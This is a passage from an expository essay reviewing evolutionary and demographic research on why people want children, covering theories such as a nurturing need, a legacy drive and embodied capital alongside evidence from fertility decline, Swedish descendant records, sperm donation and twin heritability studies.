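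By the time Foster wrote, many industrial countries had spent thirty years with too few births to replace the population, and demographers wondered whether there was a limit to how low fertility could fall. Foster used her theory to predict that it had probably fallen about as far as it could, because the need to nurture, together with social pressure, would make most women want at least one child. A country in which most women were content to have none would refute this prediction but not quite the theory, since those women might be satisfying the same need by looking after nieces, patients or dogs. Because Foster relies on social pressure as well, a defender could also say that the pressure had weakened.

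Hobcraft raises a more awkward problem for Foster's theory that a need to nurture makes women want a first child. The brain changes of pregnancy and the rewards of caring for a baby should strengthen that need, so mothers of one should want another child even more. Yet in countries with very low fertility, many stop at one. Hobcraft supposes that something must offset the drive. Perhaps one child is enough to satisfy it, or perhaps exhaustion outweighs it. Either is plausible, but if the theory is equally compatible with having one child or six, it doesn't explain family size.

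Hobcraft also suggests a simpler mechanism that might be enough, in which pregnancy itself changes the mother's brain so that she loves her baby. If so, selection need not have given her any urge to nurture beforehand. A childless woman would then have no such urge to become aware of, so it could not lead her to want a first child, as Foster proposes. But this mechanism does not account for fathers, adoptive parents or the many aunts who dote on a baby without ever having been pregnant. Hobcraft also mentions that nurturing may belong to a wider set of traits that kept parents together while their children were dependent, in which case men would share it.

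Hobcraft and Kathleen Kiernan had earlier asked why so many societies and religions developed strong norms in favour of having children if people were already strongly disposed to have them. In many cultures parents arrange marriages, and parents or in-laws then press the couple to have a first baby quickly. This is decent evidence that young couples did not always want children as soon or as much as their elders wished. It is weaker evidence that they did not want children at all, since societies also have laws against neglecting children, and most parents would feed their children without such laws.

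In-laws may want labour, an alliance or an heir, but some may simply want grandchildren, which is close to wanting the family line to continue. Newson, Postmes and colleagues (2006), in *Influences on Communication about Reproduction*, tested whether people judge reproductive decisions differently when a relative is making them. They recruited 379 women, most of them British, and gave each woman one of 16 stories in which a childless woman called Nicola asks an older woman called Barbara whether she should have a baby. The stories varied in whether Barbara was Nicola's mother or a friend, whether Nicola had a willing husband or would be raising the child without its father, and whether she was young enough to wait or running out of time.

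The participants wrote Barbara's reply and then gave their own opinion. Those who had played the mother were more inclined to favour the choice that would do more for Nicola's reproductive success, whether that was having a baby soon or waiting. Newson and colleagues think that even a weak bias of this kind could maintain norms that favour having children wherever people mostly talk to relatives. If so, selection could have kept births going partly through what people wanted for their daughters. The experiment can't show this, though, because the women were playing a part and knew how mothers are supposed to talk. A mother who cared only about Nicola's happiness might also tell her to wait for better circumstances, or to hurry before it was too late.

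### Turke and the goal of raising children well

Newson and colleagues offered their account partly as an alternative to one by Paul Turke, the anthropologist who argued with Symons about counting children. In 1989 Turke proposed that people have no strong built-in wish to conceive, apart from their desire for sex. But he thought that once people have children, raising them to be healthy and able to compete with their peers becomes "one of the strongest of all consciously held goals".

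This is the desire to care for a child who is present, extended over decades. It takes more abstraction than responding to crying, because a parent has to picture the adult the child might become and work backwards to the school or dowry needed. But it starts only once there is an actual child. Turke and Foster disagree here about something we could observe. If Turke is right, a couple who never conceive should mostly not mind, unless other people make them feel ashamed, whereas under Foster's theory they could grieve for a child who never existed.

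Turke added that evolved mechanisms track how many committed helpers a couple has. The idea makes sense for a species that breeds as fast as ours. Newson and colleagues report that human births typically come two and a half to three and a half years apart, compared with four to five years for chimpanzees and nearly eight for orangutans. A human mother therefore has several dependent children at once and can manage only with help. *Family and fertility* (Sear, 2017) calls help between generations a cross-cultural universal. In Turke's account, when young people move to a city and leave their mothers and sisters behind, the mechanism detects a shortage of helpers, even if the couple are rich, and they have only a few children and invest heavily in them.

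Researchers could test Turke's explanation by comparing women who have relatives nearby with women who don't, but women who stay near their mothers may also be more traditional or less interested in a career. McAllister, Pepper and colleagues (2016), in *The evolved psychological mechanisms of fertility motivation*, found that much of the research on why people have children consists of correlations like this one, and that the experiments include few people outside rich Western countries. A fairer test would need helpers to arrive or leave for reasons unrelated to what the mother wants. It would also have to separate Turke's explanation from the one that Newson and colleagues prefer, since a grandmother who looks after the baby often also encourages the mother to have another.

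In 1990 Turke argued more broadly that consciousness evolved to deal with the new social conditions that people with culture keep creating. By consciousness he meant the ability to imagine scenarios using information from more specialised mechanisms. If he was right, people might serve their fitness even in circumstances that no ancestor had met, by thinking them through.

One of his examples came from Tibet, where some women had several husbands at once. Crook and Crook had compared how many children these marriages and others produced, and concluded that the custom raised fitness under certain recent conditions. Symons objected that these conditions included landed estates, monasteries, landlords and taxes, none of which had existed long enough for selection to fit the mind to them. This is a good objection to a special mechanism for sharing wives, but a weaker one to Turke's claim about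 planning, which was meant to cover exactly such cases.

Symons had other objections that do apply to Turke's hypothesis. He agreed that people imagine the future and make plans, but he thought the hypothesis was close to a tautology. To the extent that people behave adaptively, something in their heads must be producing that behaviour, and the hypothesis doesn't identify what it is. It also can't be disproved. If the Tibetan marriages had produced fewer children, nobody would have concluded that people can't learn or imagine. Symons also found it odd to call a mechanism for maximising fitness "consciousness" when Turke's allies insisted that people do not consciously try to maximise it.

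Symons describes the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk home the same day for enough tobacco and cannabis to last twelve hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods. Among the men, smokers were poorer, and poorer men were less likely to find wives. The Efe were using considerable foresight in a new situation to get something that probably kept some of them from marrying.

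Most couples in rich countries choose to have small families, as Symons also notes. This is a serious problem for Turke's 1990 claim, because a planning mind should have used a novelty like contraception to the advantage of its genes. It is not a problem for his 1989 theory, in which he did not claim that people strongly want to conceive. Turke could reply that couples plan well but misjudge how much help they have. But then they are planning around an old cue that no longer indicates what it once did, which is what Tooby and Cosmides said about saccharin.

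### Aarssen and Altman's legacy drive

In the most abstract of these theories, children are a means of surviving death. Aarssen and Altman (2006), in *Explaining Below-Replacement Fertility and Increasing Childlessness in Wealthy Countries*, propose that selection gave people two drives that led to descendants, a sex drive and what they call the legacy drive, a desire to "leave something of oneself" for the future. People knew they could do this by having children, so those who felt the desire strongly tended to have more descendants, many of whom inherited it.

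The desire to live on is the perpetuation desire, one of the six. Aarssen and Altman, biologists at Queen's University in Canada, borrow Richard Dawkins's word "meme" for an idea, skill or habit that people pass on by imitation or teaching. A woman can leave memes behind by writing books, building a business or converting people to her religion. Aarssen and Altman think, as Diotima did, that such a legacy can satisfy the desire better than a family can, because a descendant's genes are only partly hers, while a theorem with her name on it is entirely hers.

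A drive that could easily lead people away from having children ought to have died out or become more specific. Aarssen and Altman explain its survival by men's power over women. A man could pursue fame or conquest and still have a large family, because women did most of the work of raising it, and success helped him attract wives. Men also could never be certain that their children were their own, so achievement gave them a second way to leave something behind. Women had little chance to pursue achievements, and men largely forced them to bear children whether or not they wanted to. Of the 4,000 most accomplished people in one survey of history from 800 BC to 1950, only about 2% were women.

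When women gained their own money and control over their fertility, they could act on the same legacy drive as men. Time spent on a career or a cause now left them less time for children. Men had to do more of the child-rearing, so they faced the choice too. Aarssen and Altman call this "transmission competition" and offer it as an explanation of low fertility and childlessness in rich countries. They expect selection to eventually favour people with a strong "parenting drive", either because they seek a legacy through children or because they want children for their own sake. This implies that most women have not had a strong parenting drive so far, which contradicts Foster's view.

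A later version of the theory, in Aarssen and Altman (2012), *Fertility Preference Inversely Related to ‘Legacy Drive’ in Women*, adds the fear of death. In this account, our ancestors became conscious enough to know that they would die, and suffered for it. They took comfort in believing that they would in some sense live on if their memes did. Aarssen and Altman call this belief a delusion. For most of the past, a person's own children were the main carriers of those memes. Parents taught them songs, skills and loyalties, and felt that something of themselves would go on. Because children also carried their parents' genes, people who took this comfort in having children passed on the tendency to do so. Aarssen and Altman also propose a drive for leisure, which distracted young adults from death for long enough to have some children.

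On this version, parents mainly want a child whose mind resembles their own. A father with only a legacy drive would be delighted by an adopted son who took over his workshop and disappointed in a biological son who despised everything he stood for, however many grandchildren that son produced. Aarssen and Altman count adoption as a way of leaving something of oneself, but Foster's theory explains it more simply, as a way to get a child to look after.

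It is hard to say what would refute the legacy drive, because so many activities count as expressions of it. Aarssen and Altman's list includes education, philanthropy, fashion, popularity with a wide circle of friends and membership of clubs. Almost anyone busy with something other than children is doing one of these. They also say the drive does not require an expectation of success, so a person who leaves no legacy can still have it. Religion was on the list in 2006, with celibate priests and nuns as a prime example. But in the survey they published in 2012, women who cared more about inspiring others with their religion wanted more children, and Aarssen and Altman concluded that religious devotion does not compete with having them.

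Many of the same activities bring status in this life. Alexander (1990) suggested that the goals people seek may be several steps removed from reproduction. Status may bring power, power may bring wealth, and wealth may provide the means to raise children, even for a person who vehemently denies caring about reproductive success. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, describes the view that humans evolved to strive for sex and status and not for any particular family size, and lists models in which people have fewer children to win or keep prestigious positions. A lawyer who puts off having a baby until she becomes a partner fits these models, whether or not she has thought about her legacy.

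To tell a legacy drive apart from a desire for status, we would have to look at cases where they lead to different choices. Suppose a composer learns that her symphony won't be performed until after her death, and that nobody now alive will ever hear about it. If she wanted only status, she would give it up and write something else, but if she had a legacy drive, she would finish it. Many people have cared about wills and tombs, so at least some of them did wish to leave something behind, but it is hard to show that selection favoured this wish.

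Aarssen and Altman's own account of history makes this harder. They say that men largely decided whether women had children, so a woman's wish for a legacy can have made little difference to how many she had. They do suggest that such women passed the drive on to sons who could act on it. But in 2012 they also suggested that men's reproductive success depended far more on sexual desire than on wanting a legacy through children. If women had little choice and men mostly had children because they wanted sex, a legacy drive would have had little effect on how many children people had. As they said in 2006, their account of male control also applies mainly to the period after people stopped living as hunter-gatherers, which is about the last ten thousand years, so it can't explain what protected the drive before then.

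The desire to live on through descendants could be a by-product of other traits, without selection having favored it directly. People who can imagine next winter can also imagine the world after they have died. They already care about their children, friends, reputation and work, and there is no reason this concern should stop at their own death. They also fear dying, as we would expect of an animal that evolved to avoid danger. Together, these traits will lead many people to want something of themselves to last, even if that wish never led anyone to have more children. For selection to have favored the wish itself, people who felt it strongly must have had more surviving descendants than equally lustful, affectionate and ambitious people who did not.

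## What people do when sex no longer leads to children

A couple who use contraception carefully can have sex for thirty years without having a child, so their choice to stop or continue using it is some evidence of whether they want children as well as sex. The choices of wealthy people are also useful evidence, because if they can easily feed another child and don't have one, lack of food is presumably not the reason.

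Hobcraft and Kiernan asked in 1995 whether evolution predisposed us to have sex or to reproduce. Hobcraft explains that the two answers lead to different expectations about very low fertility. If people inherited only a desire for sex, births should fall once they can have sex without pregnancy, because they have no innate reason to keep having children. If they also inherited a direct wish to reproduce, then wherever fertility is very low, some stronger desire or constraint must be overriding that wish.

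Birth rates are now very low in much of the world. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. In 2024 the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if that year's birth rates applied throughout her life, was about 1.6 in the United States and 0.75 in South Korea. More than a quarter of Japanese women born in the mid-1970s have no children.

Yearly birth rates can mislead because they fall even when women are only postponing children. The economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine, in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (2025), therefore followed people born in the same years as they aged. Childlessness had risen at every age they could observe, and people were having fewer children in total, so delay can't fully explain the decline. They conclude that short-term changes in incomes or prices can't explain it either. They attribute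 it to "shifting priorities", a broad change in what adults want from life, with parenthood mattering less than it did.

This is weaker evidence than it first seems for the view that people inherited only a desire for sex, because parenthood can slip down a list of priorities without anyone wanting it less. A woman may want a baby as much as her grandmother did and still not have one because, unlike her grandmother, she can also become a surgeon. "Shifting priorities" also describes the change more than it explains it. Kearney and Levine think that norms, economic opportunities and constraints, and wider social forces all probably contributed.

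### Smaller families before the pill

Birth rates began to fall decades before the pill went on sale in 1960, which makes it hard to blame modern contraception for the decline. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, place the first detectable fall between 1880 and 1920 in most of Europe and North America, and around the start of the nineteenth century in France. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* (2012) describes a first demographic transition, in which families went from more than five children per mother to fewer than three. In most European countries, it began in the later nineteenth century and lasted until about 1970. In a second transition, women then had their first child later and often had fewer than two children.

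So couples had been cutting births for decades by clumsier means, such as withdrawal, abstinence, early condoms and abortion. Some also married later, but Hobcraft notes that most of these declines came from limiting births within marriage. Couples who relied on withdrawal or abstinence gave up some sexual pleasure to avoid another child, which means that they had some idea of how many children were enough and could act on it.

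The fall in births is evidence against the idea that people just have sex and accept whatever follows. It is equally strong evidence against an inherited, strong wish for a large family. Better child survival explains part of the fall, since parents who wanted three grown children needed fewer births once most babies survived, but it can't explain a rate of 0.75 births per woman.

Contraception is a messy natural experiment because it improved during the same two centuries in which schooling spread, infant deaths fell and women took up paid work. Researchers can't introduce these changes separately in different countries, so they have mostly compared people within a country.

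### Status without more children

In small-scale societies, men with higher status tend to have more children. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (2016), by Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi, confirmed this by combining earlier results. If people everywhere used their advantages to leave more descendants, higher-status men in Chicago or Stockholm should also have more children.

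Sociobiology studies social behaviour as a product of natural selection. In *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), Daniel Vining disputed what he took to be its basic assumption, that people exploit favourable conditions to get more of their genes into the next generation. He found that in modern urban societies, people with more wealth, success and measured ability had fewer children. The exception was the generation that had its children between 1935 and 1960, when fertility was rising. Vining pointed out that sociobiologists cited this generation more than any other.

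Later work suggests the pattern is much less uniform. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men*, a study of 18 cohorts of conscripts, compared brothers, which removes many of the differences between families. Men with the lowest test scores had 0.58 fewer children than brothers with an IQ of 100, while men with the highest scores had 0.14 more. This is roughly the reverse of Vining's pattern. However, *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* (2023) cites a study from Iceland in which the association was negative, so the direction seems to depend on place and time.

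A survey that finds smaller families among richer people can't show whether wealth discouraged them from having children or having fewer children left them wealthier. Studies that follow people over time can at least show which came first. Stulp and Barrett (2015), in *Wealth, fertility and adaptive behaviour in industrial populations*, reviewed such studies and found that most reported a positive effect of wealth on fertility. They emphasise economic insecurity as a reason people hold back from having children.

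The kind of wealth matters as well. Stulp, Sear and colleagues (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II*, used an American survey that followed people born between 1957 and 1964 into middle age. Women with higher incomes tended to have fewer children, but people with more net worth (assets minus debts) were more likely to have children. One plausible reason is that a woman with a high salary loses a lot of income if she takes time off work to raise a child, while having a child doesn't make a paid-off house any less useful.

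These findings weaken Vining's argument that success turns people away from having children. If people become more likely to have a baby once they feel secure, at least some of them probably already wanted one and were waiting. But the findings don't support the claim that people maximise their fitness. Stulp and Barrett still conclude that people in industrial societies seem to have fewer children than would maximise their fitness, even where richer people have more.

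In *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, Pérusse (1993) studied a representative sample of French-Canadian men and found that social status did not predict how many children a man had. He then used how often the men had sex to estimate their potential fertility, roughly the number of conceptions they might have caused without contraception. Status was closely related to this estimate, accounting for as much as 62% of the differences between men. Pérusse concluded that high-status men would have had considerably more children without contraception and monogamy.

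This is close to what we would expect if selection gave men a desire for status and sex, and contraception then kept sex from leading to births. But 62% is the highest figure he reports, and it depends on men's accounts of their sex lives, which successful men might exaggerate. The result also doesn't show that these men had no wish for children. For example, a lawyer and a bus driver may each want two children and have two, and differ only in how much sex they have.

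### Counting grandchildren

A person who wanted as many descendants as possible might still have only two children. Perhaps two well-educated children with good jobs would eventually produce more grandchildren and great-grandchildren than six who had to share the same tutoring and inheritance. If so, having a small family could be a long-term strategy, which would resolve Vining's problem.

Symons thought that this kind of counting reveals little about how the mind works. Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, agree with him that people have no general mechanism for maximising fitness, and that nobody plans five generations ahead. But they object that evolutionary psychologists often assume modern behaviour is maladaptive without measuring how many descendants people leave.

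In 1995, Hillard Kaplan and colleagues used interviews with about 7,000 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, to test whether men with fewer children made up for it in grandchildren. Men with smaller families had better-educated and better-paid children, but they did not have more grandchildren. The men with the most children also had the most grandchildren.

The Albuquerque data covered only two generations of descendants and relied on men's own reports. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) used much better records. It started with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to find all their biological descendants up to the end of 2009. These people's parents had 3.2 children on average, they themselves had 1.7, and their children had 1.8.

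Small families did bring social advantages. People who grew up in families of seven or more children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation lower than those from families of one or two, enough to move an average pupil down to about the 37th percentile. They were also less likely to go to university and earned less. The benefits of a small family were largest where the parents were already well off, and most were still detectable, though weaker, among the parents' great-grandchildren.

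To find out whether these advantages ever turned into more descendants, Goodman and colleagues estimated each person's long-term fitness, *W*. For every living descendant, they worked out how many more children that descendant could expect to have, *v*, given their age, sex and existing children. They multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the original person, *r*, and added up the results:

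*W* = Σ *rv*

A granddaughter who could expect two more children would add a quarter of two, or one-half. A retired son would add almost nothing himself, because his contribution to future generations would now come through his children.

*W* rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children people had, without leveling off even for the largest families. This was true of people from both richer and poorer backgrounds. If small families were a good long-term strategy, *W* should have been highest for people with a moderate number of children. Long-term fitness had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of children and 0.97 with the number of grandchildren.

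Family size wasn't randomly assigned in the Swedish records, so parents of six may have been healthier or more religious than parents of two. If they passed those traits on, that could have hidden some of the disadvantage of growing up with many siblings. Sweden also has an unusually generous welfare state, so a sixth child there loses less than one elsewhere might. Some theorists think that small, rich families would do better in a famine or a collapse, which the records don't include. But Colleran reports that researchers who modelled such crises found it extremely difficult to identify conditions in which slow-breeding lineages outlasted fast-breeding ones.

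It is unclear whether, even in the past, people had the number of children that maximised their fitness. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (2008) found a trade-off between the number of children and the children's later success in church records of three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But such a trade-off may be too weak to make a small family the best choice. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (2016) reviews the evidence from before the demographic transition. Children with many siblings were often more likely to die, but the added risk was rarely large enough that parents would have had more surviving children by having fewer births. The review finds little evidence that parents maximised their fitness by limiting births more than the human body already does.

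These results are among the strongest evidence in this field that people do not maximise their number of descendants. An average Swede could have left far more descendants by having six children, as many of their neighbours did, but chose not to. The results don't rule out desires that a person can satisfy with two children, including the wish for a child and even the wish to continue a family line.

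### Who donates to sperm banks?

A man can have children through a sperm bank by giving up a few hours, while other people carry the babies, feed them and pay for university. The psychologist David Buss asked why, if men had the goal of maximising their fitness, they weren't lining up to donate. Symons imagined a world in which people did have that goal. Men would compete fiercely to donate, and the people running sperm banks would constantly have to worry that male employees were adding their own sperm.

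Most men never think of donating sperm, which is strong evidence that men in general lack a desire to spread their genes by whatever means are available. Clinics do turn many applicants away, usually limit how many families may use one donor, and in some countries must let the children learn who he is. But a man who strongly wanted to spread his genes would put up with these obstacles, just as people put up with much worse for money or love.

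The argument has less force against the other desires. A man who wants a child generally wants one he can know and bring up, and an anonymous donor can do neither. Donating also doesn't give a man an heir to his name or farm. Even a man who badly wants his line to continue may not count children as continuing it if he will never meet them and they will think of another man as their father.

Sperm donors usually tell researchers they wanted to help people who couldn't have children, or that they needed the money. A minority also say they like the idea of having genetic offspring. These answers probably understate that motive, because donors have good reason to sound generous rather than vain. Even so, if spreading one's genes were a powerful and common desire, clinics would hardly need to pay donors or advertise for them.

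A few men have had children on the scale that Symons's imaginary maximisers would want. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered Jonathan Meijer to stop donating sperm after he had fathered at least 550 children. His lawyer said Meijer wanted to help people who could not otherwise conceive. But the court found that he had misled parents about how many children he already had. A wish to help doesn't explain that very well, since the parents could have used another donor.

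Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, says that he has more than 100 children through sperm donation. By his own account, he began as a favour to a friend, and a clinic then persuaded him that good donors were scarce. In 2025 he said that all of these children would share his fortune equally with the ones he had with partners. He seems to regard them as his heirs, which is closer to wanting a line of descendants than to wanting only copies of his genes. A man who wanted only copies would have no obvious reason to leave money to children who already existed.

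Even Symons's joke about the staff has come true. Donald Cline, a fertility doctor in Indianapolis, secretly used his own sperm to inseminate patients in the 1970s and 1980s, and DNA tests have since identified more than 90 of his children. We don't know why he did it. He may have done it for convenience, for power over his patients, or because he enjoyed the thought of having so many children.

These men show that a person can pursue, or at least happily tolerate, having an enormous number of genetic children. But hundreds of millions of men could have tried something similar, and very few have. If men in general had evolved a desire for this, as they evolved a desire for sex, men like Meijer would be common.

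### Why families shrank

Lam (2003), in *Evolutionary Biology and Rational Choice in Models of Fertility*, writes that the biggest challenge for any theory of human fertility may be explaining why births fell so far while living standards rose so much. The proposed explanations imply different things about what people want.

The simplest explanation for falling fertility is that old drives misfire in a new environment, as the taste for sugar does, and that two hundred years is too short for selection to correct them. Colleran observes that many evolutionary psychologists hold this view but hardly anyone has developed it into a theory of fertility decline. As it stands, the idea doesn't explain why French couples began to limit their families decades before most of their neighbours, who presumably had the same drives.

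Kaplan and colleagues offer a fuller account, which they call embodied capital theory. Embodied capital is whatever a person builds up in their body and brain, such as strength, skill and knowledge. Human foragers live on foods that are hard to get. Their children don't produce as much as they eat until late adolescence or early adulthood, whereas chimpanzees reach that point soon after the age of six. Foragers don't reach their peak at the hardest tasks until their mid-thirties. Parents who noticed which skills were useful and helped their children learn them would have had more successful children, so selection should have made parents sensitive to how much their children gain from being taught.

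A parent's budget then limits the number of children. If *I* is the income available for children and *k* is the average amount spent on each, the number of children is

*n* = *I*/*k*

A couple with $600,000 to spend can raise six children at $100,000 each or two at $300,000. When income rises, the number of children should rise too, unless spending per child rises faster. Kaplan and colleagues think it did. Modern wages depend heavily on education, so extra years of school keep raising a child's future income, whereas extra years of learning to hunt would have stopped helping much sooner. Falling child mortality also raises spending per child, because parents now expect to support every child to adulthood.

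This theory also explains why prosperity once led to more births. Among foragers, wealth was mostly food, and a better-fed woman who nursed for a shorter time conceived again sooner. She didn't have to want another child for this to happen. Money does not affect ovulation in this way. If Kaplan and colleagues are right, the positive link between resources and children in traditional societies is poor evidence that people there wanted more children.

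The Albuquerque and Uppsala results fit this account well because small families gained in education and income but not in descendants. Parents seem to pursue their children's success as an end in itself, even though it no longer leads to more grandchildren. This desire concerns children whom parents already have or expect to have, so it doesn't explain why some people choose to have none. A defender of the account would have to add that careers and other pleasures also compete with parenthood.

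Competition for status might explain part of the fall in fertility without any concern for children, as in the models of competition for prestigious positions that Colleran lists. Other people then copy those who win. Copying successful people is usually a sensible way to learn because it saves time, but it is hard to know which of their habits made them successful. A shopkeeper who admires a schoolteacher may copy her reading, her manners and her small family, even though only the reading helped her succeed. Hobcraft notes that higher-status people usually had fewer children than others early in the fertility decline, as we would expect if others copied small families from them. However, embodied capital theory predicts the same pattern, because educated parents had the most to gain from educating their children.

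Newson and colleagues attribute smaller families to reduced contact with relatives, who encourage births more than friends do. Their explanation doesn't depend on prestige. When people move to cities, go to school and take jobs, they spend less time with their mothers and aunts and more with people who have no genetic interest in their babies. Fewer of the people around them urge them to have children, and norms slowly shift towards smaller families.

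These explanations can all be partly true. Colleran suggests that the origin, spread and persistence of small families may each have different causes. For instance, a few professionals might limit their families to pay for school, their neighbours might copy them, and a generation later everyone might think of two children as normal. The cultural explanations imply that any wish for children that people inherited doesn't specify a number very firmly, since people with the same human nature had more than five children per mother in 1850 and have fewer than two today.

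### Fewer only children than chance predicts

Averages hide something that is more favourable to a wish for children. In their American survey, Stulp and colleagues compared the number of surviving children people had by the age of 45 or more with what would happen if everyone had children at random at the same average rate. The standard formula for this is the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of having exactly *k* children when the average is *m* is

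*P*(*k*) = *e*⁻ᵐ*m*ᵏ/*k*!

With an average of two children per person, chance alone would leave about 14% of people with no children, 27% with one, 27% with two, and the rest with three or more. In fact, far fewer people had none or only one, and among white Americans there were about twice as many two-child families as expected by chance.

If people simply had sex and took precautions with varying care, their numbers of children would vary more than chance predicts, but these Americans' numbers varied less. Most of them must have been aiming for a particular number and made sure of having at least one child. This is good evidence that having children was a goal for them and not just a side effect of sex. The number they aimed for probably came from their culture, since Stulp and colleagues interpret the cluster at two as a sign of a social norm. They also say that the Poisson distribution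 is a debatable standard of comparison, because couples don't have children at random.

Mace (2014), in *When not to have another baby*, goes further. She thinks that evolution easily explains a desire for children, and that the wish to produce and raise genetic offspring underlies people's reproductive decisions. In her view, the harder question is why people ever stop having children. She cites her work with David Lawson on British ten-year-olds, in which boys who lived with a stepfather were slightly shorter than boys who lived with both genetic parents, probably because of stress. But this result concerns how adults treat existing children. A man who had never wished for children, but loved the ones he had known from birth, would also treat them better than he treated a new partner's son.

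The Americans in the survey were born by 1964, and Kearney and Levine found that childlessness has risen since. That makes the younger generations a better test of Foster's prediction that most women would go on wanting at least one child. But birth records don't distinguish a childless woman who wanted a child from one who never did. Kaplan and colleagues argue that many educated people have fewer children than they hoped for because they spend years on training and looking for the right partner, until it is too late.

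## Twin and genetic studies of wanting children

A woman who wants four children may have inherited the wish, or she may have enjoyed growing up with three siblings. We can't tell which from the resemblance between parents and children. The statistician Ronald Fisher found a correlation of 0.20 between parents' and children's family sizes among about 2,000 British aristocrats. Because parents and children share half their genes, he doubled the figure and attributed 40% of the differences in family size to genes. But *The Biodemography of Fertility* (Mills and Tropf, 2015) points out that families also pass on education and money, which affect how many children people have. In *Genetic Influences on Fertility*, Rutter (2003) gives an example of how family data can mislead: two researchers, as a joke, used it to argue that a single recessive gene causes people to attend medical school.

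### How twins separate genes from upbringing

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of either kind usually grow up together. If identical twins are more alike in some trait than fraternal twins, genes presumably explain the extra similarity.

A twin study divides the differences between people into three shares. Heritability, *h*², is the share that goes with genetic differences. The shared environment, *c*², covers whatever makes children from one home alike, such as their parents' religion. The unshared environment, *e*², is everything else, including whom each twin married, luck and mistakes in the data. If *I* is the correlation between identical twins and *F* the correlation between fraternal twins, then

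*I* = *h*² + *c*²

*F* = ½*h*² + *c*²

Subtracting the second line from the first and doubling the result gives *h*² = 2(*I* − *F*). *What Explains the Heritability of Completed Fertility?* (Briley, Tropf and Mills, 2016) reports, in its American half, a correlation in number of children of 0.35 for identical twins and 0.21 for fraternal twins. Heritability was therefore 2 × 0.14, or 28%. The shared environment accounted for 7% of the variation and the unshared environment for the remaining 65%.

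These shares describe differences between people, so a trait that everyone has to the same degree has no heritability. Genes build our fingers, but most people who have fewer than ten lost them in accidents, so the heritability of finger number is close to zero. If every human had inherited an equally strong wish for children, twin studies would find no heritability for that wish either. Finding some heritability would show that genes help explain why some people want children more than others, but not whether selection gave the wish to all of us. As Tooby and Cosmides argued, high heritability is usually evidence against the varying part of a trait being an adaptation.

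The method also assumes that identical twins don't have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. Rutter thinks this assumption often fails. For example, parents' hostility is more similar towards identical twins than towards fraternal twins, and it affects antisocial behaviour, which is associated with having children young. These failures inflate heritability estimates, but Rutter doubts that they could explain all of the estimated heritability, and thinks it would hardly matter for theory if an estimate of 40% should really be 30%.

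### Danish twins and the first attempt to have a child

The best-known work on this subject uses Danish twins. Kohler, Rodgers and Christensen (1999), in *Is Fertility Behavior in Our Genes?*, studied people born between 1870 and 1910 and between 1953 and 1964. Among women born in the 1880s or after 1955, genes accounted for about 30–50% of the differences in fertility. The share was much smaller for women born in the other years studied, and generally smaller for men.

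Heritability was high among women from generations that deliberately limited births and had relatively equal opportunities. Kohler and colleagues concluded that genes mostly affect people's motives for having children. If genes mattered mainly through fecundity, the biological ability to conceive, we might expect them to matter most where nobody was limiting births. The demographer Richard Udry had similarly argued in 1996 that inherited inclinations make little difference where custom determines when people marry and how many children they have, but more once people are free to choose.

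*Behavior genetic modeling of human fertility* (Rodgers, Kohler and colleagues, 2001) analysed a 1994 survey that asked twins how old they were when they first tried to have a child, using answers from those born between 1953 and 1959. This question gets closer to motives because it leaves out accidental pregnancies and doesn't depend on how long conception took. Mills and Tropf report the heritability of age at first attempt as 0.52 for women and 0.35 for men, compared with about 0.30 for the number of children in both sexes.

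Mills and Tropf call this key evidence that some of the genetic influence on fertility works through conscious decisions. Some of it probably does, but the amount is small. About 10% of the genetic variation in number of children overlapped with the genetic variation in age at first attempt. Since genetic variation accounts for about 30% of the differences in family size, the overlap accounts for about 3%. Age at first attempt is also a poor measure of how much someone wants a child. A woman who has longed for a baby since she was 20 may not meet a willing partner until she is 33, while a less eager woman who marries at 21 may start trying at 22.

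Hobcraft doubts the estimates themselves, beginning with the peak in the 1880s. Denmark set up its twin registry in 1954, when the oldest twins were 84, and sometimes had to ask a co-twin or another relative about them. The family sizes recorded for the earliest-born twins look too small, which suggests bad reporting or an unusual group of survivors. Kohler and colleagues also smoothed their results across neighbouring years, so a single odd year could look like a change lasting a decade. Among men born between 1870 and 1889, identical twins were *less* alike than fraternal twins, which would make heritability negative under the formula.

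The split between genes and upbringing also looks unstable. Hobcraft describes a related Danish study of early childbearing in which the shared environment accounted for half of the differences among people born between 1945 and 1952, and genes for none. Among people born between 1962 and 1968, genes accounted for half and the shared environment for none. Social change could explain the reversal, as Udry's argument implies. But the method may instead be failing to separate the two influences, since their shares moved in opposite directions while the total stayed the same.

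Hobcraft also questions the use of age at first attempt, meaning the age at which people first tried for a baby. People in their thirties may not remember when that was. In the wider group born between 1953 and 1964, age at first attempt was not clearly more heritable than the number of children or having any child.

Kohler and Rodgers (2003), in *Education, Fertility, and Heritability*, argue that the swings in heritability are real because they appear at both of Denmark's great falls in fertility. Some support comes from a study, cited by Mills and Tropf, of 100,000 pairs of siblings born in the Dutch province of Zeeland between 1810 and 1870. Heritability rose as families began to shrink, especially among women in towns and in places with liberal churches. Rutter remains sceptical of such trends. Nobody had a good explanation for why the heritability of educational attainment in Norway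 rose for men but not women, or why another study found that the heritability of smoking rose for women but not men.

### What the heritable differences consist of

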